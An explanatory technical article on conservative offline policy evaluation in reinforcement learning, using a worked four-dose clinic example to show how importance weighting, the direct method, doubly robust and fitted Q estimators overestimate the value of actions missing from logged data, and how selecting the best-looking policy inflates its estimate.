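# Conservative offline policy evaluation and the overestimation of unseen actions

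## What does offline policy evaluation estimate, and from what?

Offline policy evaluation, or off-policy evaluation, uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. A hospital might use files on patients whom its doctors dosed in their usual way to estimate how such patients would fare under a new dosing rule. A website might use logs of the advertisements it showed to estimate what another way of choosing them would earn. The problem belongs to both statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to choose by using the rewards that follow them.

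A new rule is worth evaluating because it acts differently from the old one, but the records contain the least data where the two rules differ, and estimates there can be far too high. Conservative methods are designed to err on the low side. Most modify one of three standard estimators: importance weighting, the direct method, or a combination of the two.

### Policies, values and coverage

The simplest setting, called a contextual bandit, has one decision per case. A patient arrives with characteristics $x$, a doctor chooses an action $a$, and someone scores the outcome as a number $r$, the reward. The doctor's choice for one patient doesn't affect the next. According to Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, the main difficulty is that the record contains only the reward of the chosen action. If the doctor gave dose A, nobody finds out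 what dose B would have done for that patient.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written $\pi(a\mid x)$. "Always give dose B" is a policy that puts probability 1 on B. The value of a policy is the average total reward it would earn in use, and with one decision per patient the total is a single reward:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r\,]$$

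A policy's value is the average reward over many draws, where each draw takes a patient from the population and lets the policy choose an action. The logging policy $\mu$, which many papers call the behavior policy, made the recorded decisions. The target policy $\pi$ is the one whose value the analyst wants. Evaluation takes the target policy as given. Offline policy learning is a separate task that relies on the same estimates to search a class of policies for the one with the highest estimate.

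Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. The usual minimum requirement is that $\mu(a\mid x)$ is above zero wherever $\pi(a\mid x)$ is, a condition called common support, full support or positivity. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that many real systems violate it. For instance, a recommender with a large catalogue of films may give only a small percentage of them any chance of being shown. The condition is also rather weak, since an action with a logging probability of 0.01 satisfies it but has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 records. An action is unseen in a given situation if it is absent from the data there, whether because the logging policy never takes it or by chance.

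People accept these difficulties because running a policy to see how it does may be "expensive, risky, or unethical/illegal" (Jiang and Li, 2016, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). A website can experiment on its users, with some expense and delay, but a hospital or the maker of a self-driving car often can't. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives both health care and self-driving cars as examples. Simulation is an alternative, but accurate simulators of patients, customers or students are hard to build (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). In medicine, offline estimates are used mostly to screen policies before further testing. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) places them on the third of six rungs of evidence, below stress tests,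 prospective studies and monitoring after launch.

### Four doses and a hundred patients

An example small enough to check by hand shows how the estimators behave. A clinic gave each of 100 patients one of four doses, and each treatment either succeeded (reward 1) or failed (reward 0). For simplicity, the patients are interchangeable, so there is no $x$.

| Dose | Logging probability | Patients | Successes | True success rate |
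|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 90 | 54 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.09 | 9 | 6 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | – | 0.10 |

The analyst sees every column except the last. The treatment actually gets worse as the dose rises, and "always A" is the best policy, but the observed success rates rise with the dose, from 0.60 for A to 0.67 for B and 1.00 for C. A little luck is enough to produce this reversal, since the nine patients on B did only slightly better than expected and C had only one patient, who happened to do well.

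The plain average of the 100 rewards, 0.61, is a good estimate of the logging policy's value (the true value is 0.588). It is harder to estimate the value of any policy that mixes the doses in different proportions.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects the proportions. Each record counts more if the target policy would have taken that action more often than the logging policy did, and less if it would have taken it less often. The importance weight is the ratio of the two probabilities, and the estimate is the weighted average reward:

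$$w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)},\qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)=\frac{w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n}{n}$$

For "always A", each of the 90 patients on A gets a weight of 1/0.90, about 1.11, and everybody else gets 0. The estimate is 54 × 1.11 / 100 = 0.60. For "always B", the weight is 11.1 and the estimate is 0.67. For "always C", the single patient on C gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. That patient recovered, so the estimate is 100 × 1 / 100 = 1.0, although the policy's true value is 0.30.

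The method needs coverage and the logging probabilities. With both, it is unbiased, meaning that if the clinic could collect its 100 records over and over, the estimates would average out to the true value. This is also true of "always C". In about 74% of such repetitions, no patient both receives C and recovers, and the estimate is 0. In about 22%, exactly one patient does, and the estimate is 1. In the remaining 4%, the estimate is 2 or more, which is impossible for a success rate. The average is 0.30, but none of the individual estimates is close to that value.

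Dudík and colleagues observe that website operators often know the logging probabilities very well, since their own software made the choices, and that variance, the scatter between repetitions, therefore tends to be a bigger problem than bias for importance weighting. When doctors made the choices, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from the same records, and errors in small probabilities cause large errors in the weights.

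What happens to dose D is easy to overlook. Under "always D" every recorded patient has a weight of zero, so the estimate is 0. The formula gives no error and no warning. Sachdeva and colleagues work out the general case: the bias of importance weighting equals minus the reward that the target policy would have earned from actions with no logging probability,

$$\text{bias}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r(x,a)\Big],$$

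where $\bar r(x,a)$ is the true average reward. In effect the method fills in a reward of zero for everything the logging policy could not do. In the clinic's coding zero is the worst possible outcome, so this is cautious: "always D" gets 0 where the truth is 0.10.

Now suppose the clinic scores a failure as −1 and a success as 0. The records don't change, and neither does the order of the doses from best to worst. The estimate for "always D" is still 0, but that is now the highest possible score, and the policy's true value is −0.90. The estimates for "always A" and "always B" are −0.40 and −0.33. An analyst who picked the highest estimate would be choosing between "always C", which has data from one patient, and "always D", which has none.

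*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes the same problem with losses, where lower is better. If all losses are zero or above, a policy that avoids every recorded action gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score. Its estimated variance is also zero, so an error bar computed from the scatter of the data would not reveal the problem. Swaminathan and Joachims shift the losses so that the default value of zero is the worst case. Sachdeva and colleagues trained policies by importance weighting on logs with missing actions, and found that moving the rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a scale from −1 to 0 made the resulting policies much worse.

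The average importance weight can be used to check for this. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that it is expected to equal 1 minus the probability that the target policy gives to actions the logging policy never takes. A policy that gives A to half the patients and D to the other half has an average weight of 0.5 in the clinic's records, because the records contain no patients who were given D. Some analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which removes the dependence on where the outcome scale puts zero and usually reduces the variance, but adds a small bias. Dividing this way doesn't replace the missing data. For the half-A, half-D policy it gives 0.60, as though D worked as well as A, when the true value is 0.35. For "always D" it gives zero divided by zero, so there is no estimate.

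### The direct method

The direct method estimates a policy's value from a model that predicts rewards. The analyst fits the model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the records, asks it for the reward of each action the target policy might take, and averages:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)$$

Estimating the target policy's value from a fitted reward model $\hat r$ doesn't require logging probabilities, but the model must be accurate for the actions that policy takes. Dudík and colleagues point out that analysts typically fit $\hat r$ without reference to the target policy, so it may be inaccurate for those actions even if it fits well elsewhere.

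In the example, number the doses 1 to 4 and fit a straight line to the 100 outcomes by least squares. The result is

$$\hat r = 0.489 + 0.109\times\text{dose},$$

which predicts 0.60 for A, 0.71 for B, 0.82 for C and 0.93 for D. The line passes very close to the observed rate for A, where 90 of the patients are. Its slope comes from comparing those 90 with the ten patients on B and C, seven of whom recovered. At dose D, where the true rate is 0.10, the line is off by 0.83, an instance of what researchers call extrapolation error.

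The records could not have corrected this prediction, because no patient received D. An analyst who computed a separate average for each dose would have had no prediction for D. The figure of 0.93 depends on the assumption that success changes linearly with dose, and another curve that fits A, B and C just as well could give almost any number for D. Jiang and Li note that the error from a poorly chosen model class is usually impossible to estimate from the data, so the size of the resulting bias is unknown. However, the direct method has low variance, which means that if the data were collected repeatedly, its estimates would vary much less than those of importance weighting.

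### The doubly robust combination

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weighting only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r(x_i,\pi)$ is the model's prediction averaged over the target policy's actions. The estimator is called doubly robust because, as Dudík and colleagues prove, it is unbiased given coverage if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are accurate. A decent reward model also reduces the variance, because the large weights then multiply the gap between the outcome and the prediction, which is smaller than the outcome.

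The estimator requires the records used in the correction to be separate from those used to fit the model or design the target policy. Analysts usually split the data to achieve this. With 100 patients there is little to split, so the figures below use all the records twice.

| Policy | True value | Importance weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
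| Always B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Always C | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Always D | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

For A, B and C, the doubly robust column matches the importance-weighting column because each dose in this example was given exactly as often as its logging probability implies, so the model's contributions cancel. The same thing can happen in larger problems. In one version of *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating debt-collection policies, the estimated logging probabilities make the two estimates equal for any reward model. If the clinic had by chance given C to nobody, the two estimates for "always C" would differ a great deal, because importance weighting would give zero and the doubly robust estimate would be whatever the model predicted.

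The correction for D is zero because no patient in the data received D, so the estimate remains the model's 0.93. Sachdeva and colleagues show that, in general, the doubly robust estimator reduces to the direct method on unseen actions, and neither of its two safeguards applies.

### Sequences of decisions

Most treatments involve more than one decision. A doctor sets a dose, the patient's condition changes, and the doctor sets another. The standard description of this is a Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the patient is in a state $s_t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ follows, and the patient moves to a new state that depends on the present state and action. The value of a policy becomes the expected sum of rewards along the way,

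$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Coverage now concerns states as well as actions, since a new policy may bring patients into conditions that the old one rarely produced.

The importance weight of a recorded sequence is the product of the weights of all its steps, and these products grow very fast. Jiang and Xie give an example with a single state and two actions, where the logging policy picks each action half the time and the target policy always picks the same one. Over ten steps, about one recorded sequence in 1,024 agrees with the target policy throughout, and that sequence has a weight of 1,024. Yet the problem is easy, because half of all recorded steps show the action the target policy picks. Jiang and Li describe a step-wise version that weights each reward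 only by the decisions that came before it. This helps, but the variance can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The way around this is to estimate a Q-function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$: the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. It satisfies a recursion,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi)\,\big],$$

in which $s'$ is the next state and $Q^{\pi}(s',\pi)$ the average of the Q-function over the actions the policy would take there. Updating the value of one state from the estimated value of the next in this way is a backup. Fitted Q evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed, turns the recursion into a series of ordinary regressions and serves as the direct method for sequences:

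1. Start with any guess $Q_0$, for example zero everywhere.
2. For every recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$, compute a target $y=r+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ from the previous guess.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$, and call the result $Q_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then average the final $Q(s,\pi)$ over the starting states.

Suppose the clinic's patients came back for a second and last visit, where the target policy gives B. If the current guess for B at that visit is 0.71 and the discount factor is 0.9, a patient whose first treatment succeeded gets a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 1.64. This target is computed from the dose the target policy would give at the second visit, even if no record contains that dose, and not from the dose the patient actually received.

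Fitted Q evaluation avoids the products of weights and has a milder requirement for data coverage. Jiang and Xie measure coverage here by the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state and action and how often the data contain them. In the one-state example that ratio is 2, however long the sequence. The requirement for the model is more demanding. Each round fits a new target built from the last round's guess, so the model class has to be able to represent the backup of every function in it, a condition called Bellman completeness. Being able to represent the true Q-function is not enough. Jiang and Xie cite a classic result that the procedure can diverge even with unlimited data, exact fitting and a one-parameter linear model that contains the right answer. Switching to a richer class, the usual fix for a poor fit, can make the violation of completeness worse.

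The doubly robust estimator has a sequential form as well. Jiang and Li apply the one-step formula at every step, working backward from the end of each recorded sequence:

$$\hat V_{t}=\hat Q(s_t,\pi)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The estimated Q-function can come from fitted Q evaluation on a separate part of the data. A good estimate reduces the variance from the choice of actions. Randomness in the rewards and in the patients' progress remains, and long products of weights still magnify it.

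All of these estimators also rest on assumptions that the formulas don't show. The recorded state must include whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If the clinic's doctors had reserved dose C for patients who already looked better in ways the files don't mention, C's success would reflect which patients received it. The reward must also measure what the treatment did. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, describes a case where it did not. The analysis covered 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry of 129,033, with two decision points and six drug strategies. Importance weighting was unusable because the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative) was 0.21%. Rhee therefore used fitted Q evaluation, which put a learned policy ahead of the doctors by 0.0069, with a p-value of 0.048. Adding a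 penalty for early deterioration raised the advantage to 0.0101 and lowered the p-value to 0.0002.

The reward came mainly from a disability score three months after the stroke, and that score depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. When Rhee predicted the score and the early deterioration from the patient's initial condition and rewarded only the difference from those predictions, the advantage shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

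## Why do estimates run high for actions missing from the data?

Missing data make an estimate unreliable, but they don't by themselves make it high. The clinic's straight line predicted a success rate of 0.93 for dose D, where the true rate is 0.10, but the prediction could well have been too low instead. If four of the nine patients on B had recovered instead of six, and the one patient on C had not, the same method would have predicted a success rate of about zero for D. Estimates tend to run high because learning algorithms favor whichever action has the highest estimate. In problems with several steps, backups then spread the errors to other states and actions.

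### Three causes of extrapolation error

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that an algorithm gives to states and actions outside its data. The error enters through the regression target, which may include the estimated value of an action missing from the data. They name three related causes.

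- **Absent data.** If nobody received dose D, its estimate depends on the records of similar doses and on the form of the model. It can be arbitrarily wrong.
- **A biased picture of the transitions.** A few records of an action rarely show the true mix of results. The only patient on dose C recovered, so an algorithm that learns from this record treats recovery on C as certain.
- **A training loss weighted toward the wrong actions.** Regression minimizes the average error over the records, so it fits best where records are plentiful. The clinic's line matches the observed success rate of dose A to within a percentage point and misses that of dose C by 18 points. This is a poor bargain for anyone who wants to evaluate "always C".

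Weighting each record by how likely the target policy is to produce it would help with the lopsided loss. But it would not help when data is missing, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, because there is no record of dose D to weight. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same point about more recent algorithms.

### The error in a finite problem

When the states and actions are few enough for a separate estimate of each pair, Fujimoto and colleagues can write the error down exactly. Let $p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the share of recorded cases in which it did. Let $\hat Q$ be the Q-function computed from the recorded shares. The error is the true value minus the estimate, $\epsilon(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a)$, so a negative error is an overestimate. It satisfies

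$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon(s,a)=&\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big]\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi)\big]\\&+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a').\end{aligned}$$

The top line covers errors about the next step. Its first bracket is the amount by which the records misstate the chance of reaching $s'$. Its second bracket is the estimated value of reaching $s'$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of everything after it. Suppose patients on dose C are equally likely to return stable or worse, but the one recorded patient returned stable. If the estimated values are 0.8 for the stable state and 0.2 for the worse state, with reward and discount included, the top line equals (0.5 − 1) × 0.8 + (0.5 − 0) × 0.2 = −0.3, so the records make dose C look better by 0.3 than it is.

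The bottom line is the discounted average of the errors in the next visit's estimates, taken over the states that patients really reach and the actions that the target policy would take there. If those estimates are 0.2 too high in both states and the discount factor is 0.9, the bottom line adds −0.18, and the total overestimate for dose C is 0.48.

The data don't show which states follow an unseen action, so Fujimoto and colleagues assume that it always leads to an imaginary final state and pays the value the algorithm started with. The estimate for the action therefore equals its starting value, and whether it is too high or too low depends on what that value was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which the estimate is too low. An owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine, and the data contain no replacements at high mileage. Rawat's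 regression included a small penalty that pulls coefficients toward zero. With no records of the missing action to offset the penalty, the regression estimated its value as 0, when the true value was 4.31.

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove when the error is zero. For the estimate to be right whatever the rewards are, each result's share of the records must equal its true probability everywhere the target policy goes. If each action has one fixed result, a single record of it is enough, so the data can evaluate a policy without error for all rewards exactly when the policy takes only recorded actions. If results are random, a perfect match may take an infinite number of records.

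### How backups accumulate error

Small errors can add up to a large one because each estimate feeds the next. Suppose that every backup adds 0.1 to the estimate and that the discount factor is 0.99. A state's value then contains this step's 0.1, 99% of the next step's 0.1, about 98% of the one after that, and so on:

$$0.1+0.1(0.99)+0.1(0.99)^2+\dots=\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=10.$$

The excess is 0.96 after ten rounds of backups and 6.3 after a hundred. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would never exceed 1.

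Jiang and Xie state the general rule as an identity. The one-step error is an estimated Q-function minus its own backup. A policy's estimated value minus its true value equals the average one-step error divided by $1-\gamma$, where the average is over the states and actions that the policy would produce. Positive and negative errors cancel in this average, so the errors must mostly have the same sign to reach 10 in the example.

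Training reduces the one-step error on the recorded steps, which may not include the states and actions the target policy reaches. In Rawat's engine example, the target policy replaces the engine at high mileage, the only combination of state and action missing from the data. Rawat set its value ten units too high and solved the recursion for the other three combinations. The one-step error is zero on every recorded pair, yet the values for those pairs are 7.4 to 9.0 units too high, when the true values lie between 4 and 5.4. Keeping a high-mileage engine leads to the missing action one step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is nine units too high.

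A low training error is therefore poor evidence that the values are right. In a larger simulation, Rawat's 2,000 recorded steps covered only 11 of 4,795 possible state-action pairs. One method's squared one-step error on the data was about 1/1,500 of another's, but over the whole problem their values were off by an average of 7.38 and 7.31, a difference well within the noise.

### Why the highest-valued action is usually an overestimate

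Fitted Q evaluation backs up the value of the action that a given policy would take. If the analyst fixed that policy in advance, an error in the next value enters the target whether it is positive or negative. Algorithms that search for a good policy usually back up the highest-valued action instead. In Q-learning, the best-known of them, the target is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

and fitted Q iteration uses this target in a series of regressions. Taking the maximum lets high errors through more often than low ones.

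Suppose two doses both have a true success rate of 0.50, and each estimate is independently 0.30 too high or 0.30 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.80 unless both are low, which has a probability of one quarter. The higher estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65, so the algorithm overestimates the best available success rate by 0.15 on average.

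Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for Q-learning. They treated the model's errors as independent noise, spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. With $n$ equally good actions, each backup then adds on average

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.3$, this is 0.1 with two actions and 0.25 with ten, before discounting. If every state offers two equally good actions and the discount factor is 0.99, the excess adds up to about 10, as in the sum above, even though the noise averages to zero.

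The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. If one action is so much better than the others that the ranges of error don't overlap, it always has the highest estimate and the bias disappears. Rawat computes the bias for two engine decisions whose true values differ by 0.23. With normally distributed errors, the bias is only 0.003 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.18 when it is 0.5.

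Overestimating every action by the same amount would not change which action is chosen, but uneven errors can change it when the true values are close. Thrun and Schwartz studied a simulated robot that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, where discounting makes the values of neighboring steps almost equal. Under the worst-case conditions of their analysis, they expect Q-learning to fail on a 60-step path with five actions unless the errors stay below 0.0094. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, even though no true value could be above 1.

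With a fixed dataset, an algorithm cannot gather more experience, and the action with the highest estimate may have no data behind it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from the bias of the maximum. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that estimates for unfamiliar actions are more uncertain and so tend to have larger errors. Larger errors also make an action's estimate the highest more often than it should be. Suppose an algorithm knows that dose A has a success rate of exactly 0.60, while its estimate for a worse dose, with a true rate of 0.50, is equally likely to be 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. Half the time the worse dose appears to have a rate of 0.80, and the algorithm picks it.

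In the clinic's data, the straight line gives D the highest value, 0.93. If patients return for a second visit and the discount factor is 0.9, the target for every first visit includes 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.84 for the second. The true contribution would be 0.54 for A, the best dose, and 0.09 for D. This excess raises the first-visit value of A as much as that of any other dose, even though 90 patients in the data received A.

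*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes a correction that uses one Q-function to choose the action and another to value it. This can overcorrect and leave a downward bias. It also works best when the two functions have unrelated errors, which is doubtful for unseen actions because two models of the same form may extrapolate in the same way. The bias reverses sign when an algorithm minimizes costs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes estimated costs that are too low for control settings outside the data. A related bias appears when an analyst compares finished policies and keeps the one with the best estimate, even if no backup involved a maximum.

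### What an agent learns by acting

An agent that can act can correct an overestimate by trying the action. Suppose the clinic believed the prediction of 0.93 and gave dose D to ten patients, and one recovered. A straight line fitted to all 110 outcomes would slope downward and predict success rates of 0.62, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.20 for the four doses. The true rates are 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Ten patients would be enough to rank the doses correctly, but those ten would have received the least effective dose.

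Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates may even be useful to an agent that acts, because they lead it to try actions it has little data on, and the results then correct the estimates. With a fixed dataset, there are no new results to correct them. However many times the algorithm goes through the clinic's 100 records, the policy will move toward D, and no record contains an outcome for D that could lower the estimate.

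### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2019 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one neural network estimates the Q-function and a second learns to output actions with high estimated values. In each experiment, one DDPG agent generated data by controlling the robot, and another learned from those data without controlling it. The experiments differed in what the data contained.

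| Dataset | What it held | Learned agent compared with logging agent | Learned agent's value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All the experience from 1 million steps of training, with a lot of random noise in the actions | Much worse | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | The experience of an agent in training, with less noise; both agents learned from it as it came in | Worse in every trial | Diverged, while the logging agent's stayed stable |
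| Imitation | 1 million steps by a trained expert | Failed to learn the task | Diverged quickly |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data at the same time. The main difference was that only the logging agent's choices went into the data. When that agent overvalued an action, it soon took the action and recorded the result. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference in the states the two agents would have visited at the start was enough to cause the gap.

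Even expert data led to overestimation in the imitation experiment, because the expert rarely made mistakes and the data therefore contained little to show that other actions were bad. The learned agent extrapolated high values for actions the expert would not have taken, and soon began to take them. The estimates were also unstable in the final-buffer experiment, despite its large and deliberately varied dataset.

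In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested whether the failure was limited to robot control. They trained several algorithms on nine Atari games, using 10 million recorded steps per game from a single, partly trained player. The standard algorithms generally scored below that player. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier found that such algorithms could do about as well offline as an agent that learned by playing, but they used an agent's entire training history, 50 million steps from a long series of changing policies. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the greater variety in Agarwal's data.

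The Atari results also include failures in which value estimates fell too low. The KL-Control algorithm, which takes the lowest of several estimates when it computes its targets, often started well and then collapsed as its values diverged downward.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The failure still appears in newer studies, and some show more precisely where it occurs. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) studies continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. No data constrain the Q-function outside the region the recorded actions span, so a neural network can extend a trend there in a straight line, as the clinic's model did up to dose D. The recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest estimated values were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. Layer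 normalization, a common way to stabilize a network by rescaling its internal signals, did not change this.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop in learning algorithms. Errors accumulate on unseen actions, and the algorithm moves the policy toward those actions as it updates the policy to maximize the Q-function. A pricing simulation by Rawat illustrates how much this can reduce returns. A retailer has 30 units of perishable stock and 20 periods to sell them at one of ten prices. From 500 recorded seasons, fitted Q iteration learned a policy that earned 24.7% of the best possible return, whereas a policy that imitated the recorded prices earned 96.8%.

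Both figures reflect the setup. The recorded prices were close to optimal, which favors imitation. Rawat also left out a standard safeguard, a slowly updated copy of the network for computing targets, to show the problem in its plainest form. Fitted Q iteration stayed between 17% and 27% of the optimum even as Rawat raised the share of random prices in the data from 5% to 90%. This suggests that missing actions were only part of the problem, and that repeated maximization over noisy estimates caused much of the poor performance.

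### When no algorithm can recover the value

Better algorithms can reduce these errors, but Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that some problems are out of reach for all of them. Their setting looks favorable. An analyst describes each state and action by $d$ numbers, called features, and the true Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of these features. The data also cover all directions of the features as evenly as possible. For a problem with one step, these conditions are enough for ordinary least squares to give an accurate answer from a moderate number of records. For problems with $H$ steps, Wang and colleagues show that any algorithm may need on the order of

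$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

records to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error with 90% probability.

Their construction has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step, with two actions in every state. The data cover both actions in the ordinary states but never include the special state. The linear model still determines the special state's value, because its features are a combination of those of the ordinary states. This value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the average value of the first action in the ordinary states. In those states, the first action gives no reward and leads to the special state of the next step. Each special state therefore has $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of the next one, and any error in the estimate for the last step grows by the same factor at every step back to the start.

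With $d=8$, the factor is 2, which compounds to 1,024 over ten steps. Only the records from the last step are informative. The ordinary states at that step give a reward of either +1 or −1, and the average reward is either 0 or 1/1,024. The policy starts in the special state, and its value is 0 if the average reward is 0 and 1 if the average is 1/1,024. Telling these cases apart is like testing whether a coin lands heads 50% or 50.05% of the time, which takes on the order of a million tosses. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion.

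Wang and colleagues' result concerns the size of the error, not its direction. The policy is fixed in advance, so no backup takes a maximum. Least squares with backups is unbiased here, but its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. No single logging policy would produce the data in the main construction. They give a second version in which one does, but that result is weaker because it assumes less about what the linear model can represent.

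They also identify two assumptions that make the problem manageable. One is a small shift between the data and the target policy. At each step, they compare the features in the data with those that would follow the recorded steps under the target policy, and measure the mismatch as a factor of at least 1. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of these factors. Over 20 steps, the product is about 6.7 if each factor is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2.

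The other assumption is a form of Bellman completeness. The construction violates it because the linear model can represent the true Q-function but not the backup of a wrong guess. If completeness holds and the features are evenly spread, the number of records needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps and features.

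## Why is the estimate for the best-looking policy usually too high?

When an analyst compares several policies and reports the estimate for the one that scores highest, that estimate can be too high even if the data cover every action and no backup takes a maximum. A policy can score highest because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, and usually both contribute. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it and pay too much. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

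### How large the overstatement is

Let $V_j$ be the true value of policy $j$ and $\hat V_j$ an unbiased estimate of it. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular policy, including the one that is truly best. Averaging over repeated datasets gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat V_j\big]\;\ge\;\max_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_j\big]=\max_j V_j .$$

The two sides are equal only if the best policy gets the highest estimate every time. When it doesn't, the analyst also ends up with a worse policy. Writing $w$ for the winner, the average overstatement has two parts, neither of which can be negative:

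$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_w-V_w\big]=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j\hat V_j\big]-\max_j V_j\Big)+\Big(\max_j V_j-\mathbb{E}\big[V_w\big]\Big).$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best value on offer. The second is the average regret.

In the clinic, importance weighting is unbiased for "always A", "always B" and "always C". Suppose the clinic collected its 100 records many times, and each time the analyst chose the policy with the highest estimate. The winning estimate would average 0.79, although the best policy is worth only 0.60. The chosen policies would be worth 0.50 on average, because B or C would win about half the time. The winning estimate would therefore overstate the chosen policy's value by 0.29 on average, with 0.19 from the first bracket and 0.10 from regret. Dose C causes much of this overstatement because its estimate is the noisiest.

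A standard result gives the average overestimate when all the policies are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws as 3.08 standard deviations for 10 draws and 5.02 for 100. By symmetry, the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean, so the best-looking policy's estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard errors among 10 policies and 2.5 among 100. Cook's approximation for large samples gives about 3.2 among 1,000.

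If every policy has a true value of 0.60 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate averages 0.68 among 10 policies and 0.73 among 100. Ordinary error bars don't reveal this overestimation, because with 100 policies the usual 95% interval around the highest estimate lies entirely above the true value 92% of the time.

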